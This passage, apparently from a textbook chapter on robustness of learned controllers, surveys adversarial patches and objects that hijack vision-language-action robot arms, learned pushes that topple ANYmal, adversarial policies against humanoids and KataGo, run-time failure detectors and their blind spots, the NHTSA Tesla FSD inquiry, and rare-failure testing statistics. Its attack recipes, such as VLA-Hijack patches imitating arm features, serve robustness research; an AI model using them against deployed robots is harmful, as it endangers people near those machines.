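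In a rare failure under ordinary conditions, the policy receives an accurate, unaltered observation of an unusual situation, such as a certain shadow across the road, and acts wrongly. This situation has some probability of occurring, so it contributes to the policy's failure probability, and enough test drives would eventually include it. An adversarial example may have practically no chance of arising by itself. It then adds almost nothing to the failure probability in ordinary use, but an attacker can produce it in every run.

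### If the attacker can already edit the data

One objection to studying small changes is that an attacker who can alter the numbers passing from the camera to the network doesn't need them. The attacker could show the policy a recording of an empty road, or perhaps send their own commands to the motors. *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, by Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, accepts that an all-out attack could disable a delivery robot, but argues that a subtler attacker might want the robot to keep working and deliver the parcel to the wrong person. Small and infrequent changes are also harder to detect. These arguments apply only when the attacker needs to stay hidden.

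A better reply is that small-perturbation tests also measure how sensitive a policy is, whether or not an attacker exists. Zhang and colleagues interpret the adversary as worst-case measurement error. If a policy works under every alteration in B(s), it also works under every sensor error in B(s). They prove that

largest loss in expected total reward ≤ α·D,

where D is the most that any allowed alteration can change the policy's action probabilities. The constant α depends on the rewards and the discount γ. A policy that hardly reacts to small changes is therefore safe from them, but the guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, while the total reward is at most 100. The bound is informative only if no alteration changes the probability of any set of actions by more than about half a percentage point.

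A highly sensitive policy can still perform well in ordinary use, as the Pong policy's perfect score under random noise shows. How much a test reveals depends on whether B(s) describes errors that could occur in practice. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) criticises the usual L∞ limit as unrealistic, too restrictive in some situations and too damaging in others, and sets limits according to how much loss of reward is tolerable. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that a robot's inputs are different physical quantities, so changing them all by the same amount makes less sense than it does for pixels.

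The sensitivity argument is therefore strongest for policies with a few physical inputs. By chance, a GPS receiver can easily be two metres off in the worst direction, but a camera will practically never produce the worst pattern over 28,224 pixels. For image policies, security is the stronger reason to run these tests, and an attacker may not need access to the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that carefully placed paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy.

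## Objects, forces and opponents chosen to cause failure

An attacker can make a controller fail by changing its surroundings, without altering its data. For example, paint on a road can mislead a car even though its camera records the scene accurately. Someone could also push a robot, give it awkward but permitted commands, or compete against it in a game. Similar conditions can arise by accident, so searching for the worst of them also tests the controller.

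### Pushing a four-legged robot

Shi and colleagues trained an adversary to make walking robots fall, targeting two controllers for ANYmal. The simpler controller is "blind", meaning it senses the robot's joints and body but not the ground ahead. In simulation, the robot used this controller to walk forwards on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while the adversary pushed its body. The adversary could push with up to 100 newtons, about a fifth of the robot's weight, forwards or backwards, and with up to another 100 newtons towards one side.

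The researchers compared the learned adversary with four standard push tests that had the same force limits: a constant push of random strength, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and a random shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the standard tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made it fall every time.

A toy model shows how much timing can matter. Suppose a robot sways from side to side as it walks, and each sway is 95% as large as the one before. Let s be the sway, positive to the left and negative to the right, and let p be a push between −1 and 1:

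new s = −0.95·s + p

If the robot starts upright, a constant push of 1 never makes it sway by more than 1. Pushes of 1 in random directions partly cancel out and typically produce a sway of about 3. But if every push goes in the direction the robot is already swaying, the effects add up and the sway approaches 20. If the robot falls at a sway of 16, these pushes bring it down after 32 steps, while random ones practically never do.

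The comparison wasn't quite even, because the adversary could change its push 50 times a second, but it could also topple the robot with slower changes. In a contest with people, the researchers limited it to five changes a second, gave it control of the robot's sideways and turning commands as well, and hid the joint readings from it. It made the robot fall after 1.4 seconds on average. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics had the same controls on a joystick and five minutes each. Three of them made the robot fall, in attacks that took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average.

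A controller trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but learned pushes within the same limit still made it fall. Controllers that don't use neural networks can fail this way too. In simulation, the same method made a smaller robot fall while it was running a conventional controller, which repeatedly plans ahead using a physical model.

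### A controller that had worked underground

The second ANYmal controller was much harder to upset. The team CERBERUS had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in real underground environments, which the team won. The controller has a memory and measures the height of the ground around the robot, and it rarely failed in the field. The adversary could influence three things:

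| What the adversary controlled | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speed commands | 0.5 metres per second in any horizontal direction component, and a turning rate of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) per second |
| Error in the robot's measured orientation | 3 degrees in roll, pitch and yaw |
| Forces on the feet, like those from stumbling or slipping | 15 newtons along each axis |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so a force took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its maximum. The limit on orientation errors was realistic, since ANYmal estimates its orientation from motion sensors, and those estimates were sometimes off by almost 3 degrees even on a flat indoor floor.

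In simulation, the adversary could not make the robot fall using only commands, only orientation errors or only forces, but it could with any two of them. When the adversary could also sense the terrain, it turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase before making it fall, but on flat ground it made the robot fall without turning it first.

Shi and colleagues then tried the attack on the real robot on flat ground. They left out the forces because they couldn't reproduce them accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, both the simulated robot and the real one lost their balance, although the researchers stopped the real robot before it hit the floor. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, both robots stayed up.

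The researchers added the orientation errors in software, so a bystander could not have carried out this attack. But the errors were no larger than those ANYmal's sensors normally produce, and combined with ordinary commands they were enough to make the robot fall, despite its controller's excellent record. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", but they didn't measure how often natural errors follow such a damaging sequence, which could be very rare.

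The adversary's reward also affected whether the robot fell. When the researchers gave the adversary the negative of a walking controller's reward, the robot walked badly but didn't fall. The controller's reward mostly measures how accurately and efficiently the robot walks, and it stops accumulating when the robot falls, so the adversary gained more by making the robot walk badly for a long time. The adversary only learned to cause falls once its reward penalised it for every step on which the robot stayed up.

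### Retraining and attacking again

Shi and colleagues trained the competition controller further, with the adversary replacing the usual random disturbances 5% of the time. A new adversary then failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also stayed upright when an operator gave it extra pushes. It kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the robot had quickly fallen out of balance with the original controller. It followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

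With the simple controller, a second attack found a weakness that the first round of retraining had missed. The first adversary could push the robot towards only one side, so retraining prepared the controller for those pushes. A new adversary that could push both ways made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing towards the other side. In a related experiment, the controller's original training included no sideways pushes. One adversary exposed a weakness on one side, and after the controller was retrained, another adversary exposed a weakness on the other side. A further round of retraining made the robot sturdier on both sides.

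The researchers created these gaps on purpose, so the experiments don't measure how often real controllers have them. The results do, however, help explain why a failed second attack on the competition controller doesn't prove that it is safe. Each run of the method tends to settle on a single strategy. When the researchers changed the adversary's reward, the adversary caused other kinds of damage, such as the robot's body hitting its front leg or a knee motor exceeding its torque limit. They acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness.

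### Objects in front of a robot arm

A robot arm controlled by a VLA model responds to whatever its cameras record, so an attacker may be able to make it fail just by putting something in view. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this with small, colourful patches. Their main target was OpenVLA, a freely available model that outputs each movement as seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

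OpenVLA divides the range of each number it outputs into 256 steps and picks one, much as an image classifier picks a label. Neighbouring steps differ by only about 0.007, so picking the wrong one may not matter in practice. A patch therefore has to cause large errors, or errors that are consistently in the same direction. One kind of patch pushed the movements towards their extremes, another turned the arm away from its intended direction, and a third steered it towards movements the attacker had chosen. In simulation, the strongest patches made every attempt at some tasks fail.

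These patches relied on recordings of complete runs. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only the start of a run and some information from inside the model. The attacker then had to choose one patch for the rest of the run. When the attacker had the first 30 steps, out of a maximum of 220 to 520, OpenVLA failed in 81% of simulated runs on average. Blurring or compressing the images did little to prevent these failures.

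That 81% includes runs that would have failed anyway. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that without an attack, OpenVLA failed on the same four groups of tasks an average of 23.5% of the time with nothing added to the scene and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in place of the patch. Adding any object to the scene can therefore cause some failures, so a fair test of a patch has to compare it with an ordinary picture.

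Han and colleagues used an image generator to make patches that looked like normal pictures, so that people wouldn't notice them. Each patch steered the arm towards a chosen action, such as staying still. The patches made OpenVLA fail in 86% of simulated runs, even though the researchers made them without access to the model's parameters. The failure rate of π₀-FAST, a model that outputs chunks of actions, rose from about 15% to 100%. By default, the researchers allowed about 200,000 queries to the model for each patch. An attacker could make that many on a private copy, but probably not on a working robot without anyone noticing.

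In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a ball with a 3 cm radius and a specially designed surface. They tested it on two models, π₀ and RDT, in 13 simulated two-arm tasks. The average success rate fell by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the scene. On a clean table, it fell by a little over half. In scenes with clutter and changing light, it fell from about a third to about 2%.

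Yang and colleagues didn't report a comparison with a plain ball. But when they designed the ball's surface solely to make the arm's movements jerky, the success rate fell by only 8 to 12 points. A plain ball would probably do no more harm than that, so most of the damage from the more effective designs seems to come from the pattern.

### Results on real arms

Printing a patch changes its colours, and a real camera records it under varying light and from varying angles. Two of the studies measured how much of the effect remained:

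| Object | Model | Task | Success without the object | Success with the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch (Xiaofei Wang and colleagues) | OpenVLA | Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Printed patch (Xiaofei Wang and colleagues) | OpenVLA | Move a toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% |
| Textured ball (Yang and colleagues) | RDT | Average of five tasks | 43% | 18% |
| Textured ball (Yang and colleagues) | π₀ | Average of five tasks | 60% | 28% |

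The results for the printed patch come from 50 trials per task and condition, so chance can't explain the drops of 50 and 60 points. But the patch was 18 cm wide and high, stood on a rigid support and roughly faced the camera, so anyone in the room would have noticed it. The researchers also compared it only with an empty spot, not with an ordinary poster of the same size.

The ball is less conspicuous. On the real robot, it reduced success about four fifths as much as it did on the same tasks in simulation. Yang and colleagues don't state how many real-robot trials they ran, so it's hard to judge how precise their percentages are.

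The two other studies provide weaker physical evidence. Taowen Wang and colleagues' headline figure for task failure is 43% in the real world, against 100% in simulation. Han and colleagues demonstrated their patch on a real arm putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, carried on when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This makes a coincidence unlikely and suggests that an attacker could halt a robot at a chosen moment. However, the demonstration covered only one task and did not measure how often the attack works.

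An arm that freezes above a basket and one that swings into a person both count as failures in these success rates. The patches that steer an arm towards a chosen movement are more worrying than the drop in success rate suggests, because the attacker may be able to choose the kind of failure.

### Patches made for a different model

An attacker may not have a copy of the model that controls a particular robot. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether patches made for one model also work on others. They made each patch using a version of OpenVLA trained on photographs of real robots, then placed it in simulated scenes shown to 12 other models from three families. The patches covered 5% of the image. The table gives the share of runs that failed, averaged over four groups of tasks.

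| Patch in the image | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 5% | 8% |
| Random noise | 32% | 7% | 10% |
| Picture of a robot arm | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Best patch made with the 2024 methods | 40% | 10% | 12% |
| VLA-Hijack patch | 100% | 74% | 18% |

The 2024 methods do badly here because they target errors in one model's way of representing movements. Fu and colleagues noticed that patches made with those methods resembled robot joints, although the methods weren't designed to produce that resemblance. They suggest that a VLA model has to locate the robot's arm in the image before it can compute how to move it. They therefore designed patches that imitate the features of a robot arm and suppress those of the real one, so that the model plans its movements from the wrong starting point.

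The explanation fits OpenVLA, for which even a plain picture of an arm did more harm than random noise. It fits the other families less well, since the same picture had almost no effect on them. The VLA-Hijack patch caused 18% to 100% of UniVLA's runs to fail, depending on the group of tasks. CronusVLA, which uses several frames at once, resisted most attacks, but the study doesn't establish whether the extra frames are the reason.

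Keeping a model's parameters secret offers some protection, but probably little if the model was fine-tuned from a published one, because patches made with one version of OpenVLA transferred almost perfectly to the others.

### Opponents that win by playing badly

Unlike an object in the scene, an opponent can react to what the robot does. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) studied simulated games between two humanoid robots. The victims were published policies that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. The adversary controlled only its own body and earned a reward for winning. It trained against a victim that had stopped learning, and needed less than 3% as many training steps as the victim had taken.

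In one of the games, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won 86% of its matches without ever standing up. It crumpled to the ground in a strange position, and the runner usually fell over by itself.

The runner might have been falling because the blocker got in its way, or because it reacted badly to observing a body in that position. To find out which, the researchers replaced the numbers that described the blocker's position with fixed values, so that the runner was effectively blind to its opponent. The blind runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary, so the observation had caused the falls. Blindness made the runner worse against a normal blocker, which does get in the way.

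An adversarial policy therefore works like an adversarial example, except that the adversary must produce the harmful observation by moving its own body. Gleave and colleagues found that the attack worked better in games where the adversary's body had more moving parts, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic for policies with many inputs.

### A superhuman Go program

Robots that fall over when an opponent lies down might simply be poor players, but KataGo, a freely available program, plays the board game Go better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

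Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Human amateurs beat the same adversary easily. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, known as a cyclic group, around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it can no longer save it, and loses all of its stones in the ring.

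The same adversary sometimes beat other strong Go programs that it had never practised against, and training KataGo further on such games did not fully remove the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then used the same weakness to win more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer.

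### From the board to the physical world

Sensor noise, delay and a reality gap cannot explain KataGo's losses at Go, because the program receives the exact position, its moves take effect immediately, and it trains on the same game that it later plays. It had also practised on an enormous number of games. Even so, its record against ordinary opponents put no limit on how badly it could play in positions that those opponents had no reason to create. The same reasoning applies to a walking robot or a driving policy, because its training and tests also cover only some of the situations that physics allows.

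The Go result is much weaker evidence of how easily someone could make a physical controller fail. KataGo's opponent places half of the stones and can spend a hundred moves or more preparing a trap. Someone who pushes a robot has limited strength, and friction and the controller's own corrections reduce the effect of each push. The 97% is also not the probability of failure in ordinary use, where nobody is searching for weaknesses.

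It also matters whether people can repeat an attack once an algorithm has found it. Pelrine could take his time over each move. The adversary in the joystick contest made ANYmal fall in under a second and a half, changing its pushes and commands up to five times a second, which a person would struggle to copy. Placing a printed patch or a textured ball on the table takes no skill.

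## Why the cause of a failure is hard to find

When a car leaves the road in ordinary use, the engineer has only the outcome and perhaps a recording, whereas researchers who make a controller fail on purpose know what they changed. Diagnosis involves noticing the failure, reproducing it, finding its cause, and confirming that a repair removed the cause without adding another problem, and each of these tasks is harder when the controller is learned.

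### What gets in the way

Failures that don't end in a crash are easy to overlook, because a neural network returns a valid action for every image and gives no error message when it has no good basis for that action. A robot arm can move just as smoothly when it puts a cup in the wrong cupboard as when it puts it in the right one.

An engineer can recompute what the policy did during a failure, but only with the observations, the network's exact parameters and the timing of the commands. Testing whether different steering would have saved the car requires a simulator, and the failure may not occur there if it was caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as the battery limit that slowed ANYmal. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random, so the same start can lead to success on one run and failure on the next.

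In a hand-written controller, an engineer can often trace a wrong command to a particular line of code, such as a threshold that is too low. NVIDIA's lane keeper is a neural network with about 250,000 parameters. If such a network has learned to follow crash barriers rather than lane markings, no line of code contains that rule, and usually no single parameter does either.

The error that caused a crash may also have happened many steps earlier. In a simulator, the engineer can save the state at every step and let a trusted driver take over from different steps. If the driver can save the car from step 9,000 but not from step 13,500, the next attempt starts halfway between. For a ten-minute drive of 18,000 steps, the engineer needs about 15 attempts to find the last step from which the driver can prevent the crash, if chance plays no part. The policy may still have made its decisive mistake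 before that step, for instance by approaching a bend too fast.

Repairs are difficult because engineers can't simply rewrite the faulty rule. They usually retrain the network, which changes parameters that also determine what it does in other situations. For example, a linear policy might have one input for low sun and one for a bend, each either 0 or 1. If it steers 0.2 too little on a bend in low sun, training might correct this by raising both weights by 0.1. The car would then take that bend correctly, but it would also steer 0.1 more than before on straight roads in low sun and on bends in normal light.

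Larger networks have the same problem, but it is harder to predict. For example, extra training data made Codevilla and colleagues' policy complete fewer trips in unfamiliar weather.

### One drift, four causes

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the weaknesses of the DQN algorithm by their symptoms, mechanisms and costs. Separating symptoms from mechanisms is useful for any learned controller, because different mechanisms can produce the same symptom.

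Suppose the lane-keeping car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a straight road, and the safety driver has to take over beside an exit because the right-hand wheels have crossed the line. With a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3 metres wide, this happens when the car is more than 60 cm off centre. Close to the centre of the lane, the policy has learned to steer by

u = −0.01·d − 0.2·ψ,

where d is again the distance from the centre and ψ the heading. This rule brings the car smoothly back after a small disturbance, but at least four things could still put its wheels over the line:

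- The demonstrations never showed the car more than 50 cm off centre. A gust pushes it further than that, and the policy doesn't steer back. This is how compounding error ends.
- The policy follows the line at the edge of the road rather than the lane. At the exit, that line curves away to the right, and the car goes with it.
- The wheels respond 0.4 seconds late. The car keeps correcting an error that has already changed, so it overshoots and weaves more and more widely.
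- A knock has turned the camera by 2 degrees, or 0.035 radians. The policy adds this to the true heading, and the two terms in its formula cancel out when d is 0.2 × 0.035 / 0.01 = 0.7 metres. The car settles 70 cm off centre and stays there.

All four cases may produce the same log entry, "wheels over line, driver took over", but each explanation predicts a different test result.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result if the suspicion is right |
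|---|---|---|
| No examples of recovery | Start the car 30 cm and then 60 cm off centre, away from any exit | It returns from 30 cm but not from 60 cm |
| Wrong cue | Hide the edge line at the exit in a simulator | It stays in its lane |
| Late steering | Drive at half the speed | The weaving dies out |
| Turned camera | Drive at half the speed | It still settles 70 cm off centre |

Halving the speed distinguishes the last two causes because the car travels half as far during the delay. With this steering rule, the car can tolerate a delay of about 0.3 seconds at 20 metres per second and about 0.6 seconds at 10. The camera error produces the same offset at any speed because speed doesn't appear in the calculation of d.

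Such tests need controls. Hiding the edge line makes the image unusual, which might itself change the steering, so the engineer should also hide an equally large patch elsewhere in the image. Causes can also combine. A turned camera could push the car beyond 50 cm, where the policy has no examples, and the car would then leave the road. An engineer who straightened the camera and saw the problem disappear could easily miss the gap in the training data.

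### A different seed, a different policy

Suppose the engineer adds recordings of recoveries and retrains the network, and the car now stays in its lane. The new recordings may have solved the problem, but retraining usually also changes the random seed. This number determines all the random choices in training, such as the network's initial parameters and, in reinforcement learning, the random actions the policy tries.

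Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how much the seed can affect the result. They trained the simulated runner HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that they seemed to come from two different algorithms. If the second group had also included a change to the algorithm that had no effect, the results would have looked like clear evidence that the change mattered.

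Henderson and colleagues also found that several published programs for the same algorithm produced very different scores, because the programs differed in details that research papers often leave out. The design of the network and the scale of the reward also affected the scores. A failure can therefore come from the training program rather than from the task or the data. Bista's textbook includes a small version of DQN for debugging that receives a short list of numbers instead of images. If that version fails to learn a simple task, image recognition can't be the reason.

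To test a repair fairly, an engineer trains several policies with it and several without it, using different seeds, and compares the two groups. Suppose one seed in three produces a policy that doesn't drift at the exit, even without a repair. If the engineer trained only one new policy, a useless repair would seem to work a third of the time. With three new policies, all three would pass by luck only 1 time in 27. But training several large policies for every attempted repair is expensive. The engineer should also keep the original network, because retraining from the same data may not reproduce the failure.

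### Detecting a failure while the robot is working

Developers can't anticipate every failure, so some add a run-time detector to help notice failures, ideally before they do any damage. This program monitors the policy while it works and stops the robot or calls a person if something seems wrong.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) describes Sentinel, a detector designed for generative policies, which learn a range of possible actions for each situation and pick one at random. Sentinel uses the overlap between a policy's successive plans. If a policy plans 16 actions, carries out 8 and then plans again, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. If the old plan went left of an obstacle and the new one goes right, the policy may be about to hit it.

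Two plans can also differ by chance, so Sentinel draws many plans each time and measures the distance D between the two sets. It adds up these distances during the run:

score = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

The alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold that only a small share δ of successful test runs exceeded. Agia and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run is at most δ if the new run comes from the same conditions as the test runs. There is no such guarantee for the share of failures the detector catches.

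This check misses policies that are consistently wrong, such as one that puts an object in the wrong place or stands still. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run, a description of the task and the time limit to a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images. The model used, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds to answer on average, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to detect that a robot is stuck.

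With both checks running, Sentinel detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks with mobile robots, 18% more than either check alone. But the robot stops if either check raises an alarm, and the limit on false alarms covers only the consistency check.

Another way to detect failures is to look for unusual situations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which needs data only from successful runs. Its most effective versions use a network that learns what successful runs look like and gives a high score to anything different. In simulation, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% when each version used its best setting. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. A detector could reach 76% by catching 90% of failures while raising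 a false alarm in 38% of successful runs.

A detector of unusual situations can miss a failure in a scene that looks normal. It can also raise false alarms in new but harmless situations, a particular problem for VLA models because users want them to take on new tasks. Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore use the policy's internal features in *SAFE*. They found that these features tend to move into the same region when a VLA model is failing, even on different tasks. SAFE is a small network that computes a failure score from the features in the model's last layer. It trains on both successful and failed runs, and people only have to label each run as a whole.

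The table comes from Gu and colleagues' tests on simulated tasks the detectors had not trained on. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | OpenVLA | π₀-FAST | π₀ | π₀ reproduction, different simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's consistency check | does not apply | 85% | 48% | 62% |
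| FAIL-Detect's score (logpZO) | 53% | 83% | 73% | 75% |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 73% | 80% | 73% | 85% |

The consistency check did best on one model and no better than guessing on another. The comparison put it at a disadvantage because it drew 10 plans at a time instead of the original study's 256 and left out the other half of Sentinel. OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so its plans don't overlap. SAFE performed more evenly across the models and took less than a millisecond per step, but its average of 78% means the failed run looked safer than the successful one in more than a fifth of pairs.

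SAFE sets its alarm threshold much as Sentinel does, using successful runs on familiar tasks, so the limit on false alarms doesn't strictly apply to the unfamiliar tasks SAFE is meant for. Gu and colleagues also don't know how well SAFE would transfer to other kinds of robot or from simulation to reality.

A more recent detector, *VLA-FAIL* (2026), combines two of these signals and needs no failed runs. It checks whether the last layer's features are unusual compared with the training data, and whether successive chunks agree where they overlap. It often did better than much slower detectors on real and simulated tasks. But a policy that consistently does the wrong thing in a scene like those in the training data could pass both checks.

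Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the policy rarely fails. Suppose the detector catches 97% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, and the policy fails once in 100 runs. Over 10,000 runs, the detector would raise 97 correct alarms and 495 false ones. An operator who gets about five false alarms for every real one may start to ignore the alarms, and a developer may make the detector less sensitive.

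An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Sentinel distinguishes erratic behaviour from a lack of progress, but a robot can stand still because it learned to copy its last action, because glare has blinded its camera, or because someone has put an adversarial patch on the table.

### Tesla's warning system for poor visibility

Detectors can also fail, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a possible example in Tesla cars on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates using only cameras, and the driver must supervise it. A separate function, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well enough.

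NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In it, NHTSA raises concerns about the detection system both before and after an update.

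The regulator's documents don't make clear how much of FSD is a learned controller, meaning a network that turns images directly into steering. They describe FSD as cameras and software that detect what is on the road and project a path. Tesla refers to "FSD networks" in a post quoted in Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. There is better evidence that the visibility detector is a trained network or a similar classifier. In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how large the training, validation and test datasets were for two versions of the detector, how many examples showed fog, glare or dust, and how many errors of each kind the detector made.

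In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The agency has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect, and it still called the defect "alleged" in its July letter. It also hasn't established that an earlier warning would have prevented the crashes. At least three things could have gone wrong in each crash: the cameras may not have captured the vehicle ahead, the software may have missed a vehicle that was visible in the images, or the driver may have had time to react but not done so. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes also requires the distance driven, and the agency asked Tesla in the letter for monthly mileage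 in each driving mode.

Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the problem of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

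Several questions in the July letter concern the side effects of repairs. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what Tesla means by "regressions", a measure that appears often in its internal documents. Engineers normally use the word for something that stopped working after a software change.

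Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 questions, but *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those about individual crashes, photon counting and false detections. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because nearly all of the 55 documents Land Line found on the investigation's public page were completely redacted or were requests for redaction. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way. The investigation could end with a recall, other required changes or no finding of a defect.

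## Rare failures and the number of trials needed to see them

Engineers can only diagnose failures that have happened. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs will probably complete a 500-run test without failing. A fleet of robots that runs this policy 10,000 times a day will fail about once a day.

### The rule of three

Let p be the failure probability, the chance that a rollout drawn from the conditions of use ends in a defined failure. One rollout goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent rollouts all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how large p could still be after a test without failures, we set this to 5%:

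(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a controller's failure probability after n rollouts without a failure is about 3/n. For 500 rollouts, that is 0.6%. If the true probability were higher, 500 rollouts would all succeed less than 5% of the time. The test doesn't rule out lower probabilities, including zero and 0.5%. At 0.5%, a warehouse robot that makes 1,000 picks a day would fail about five times a day.

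A single failure in the 500 rollouts raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.95%.

The rule of three requires independent rollouts. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, ten runs from each of 50 starting positions amount to only 50 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 6% rather than 0.6%. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test.

### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

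Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how rarely a trained policy can fail. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. Each episode started from a different standing pose and lasted up to 1,000 steps, and it counted as a failure if the head dropped below 0.7 metres. The median of five separately trained policies failed once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training.

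Suppose a tester runs this policy for 10,000 episodes. The chance of seeing no fall is

(1 − 1/110,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.91.

The tester would miss the problem about 91% of the time. The rule of three would still give a valid upper bound of 0.03%, though this is 33 times the true failure probability. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, the tester needs about 3 × 110,000 = 330,000 episodes, which is more than the policy needed to learn the task.

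### Learning from weaker versions

Early in training, a policy fails much more often, and Uesato and colleagues used those failures to decide where to test the finished policy:

1. During training, they recorded each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the algorithm was adding to the actions, and whether the episode ended in failure. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the policy failed very often.
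2. They trained a small network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. They drew many starting conditions at random, used the network to rank them, and ran the finished policy from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
4. They repeated step 3 with new draws until the policy failed.

This saves time because a prediction takes far less computation than a simulated episode. Unlike an attack with adversarial examples, the method does not alter the policy's observations, and it draws every starting condition from the ordinary distribution. Any failure it finds could therefore happen in ordinary use of the simulated system.

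The researchers also tested policies in TORCS, a racing simulator. Each episode has a new, randomly shaped track, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median of five policies, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
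| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a fall. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A simpler method is to rerun the starting poses that led to falls during training. For the median humanoid policy, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall. But one of the five policies had learned to handle all of those poses, so the method found no falls, even though the policy still fell from other poses.

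### Importance weighting

A tester who picks the most difficult starting conditions sees far more failures than a user would, so the share of failed test runs greatly overstates the failure probability. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

W = (probability of this start in ordinary use) / (probability of this start in the test)

The estimate of p is the average of W × C over all test runs, where C is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

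For example, suppose one track in 1,000 has a hairpin bend. A car crashes in 10% of runs on these tracks and in one run in 100,000 on the others. Its failure probability is

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00011.

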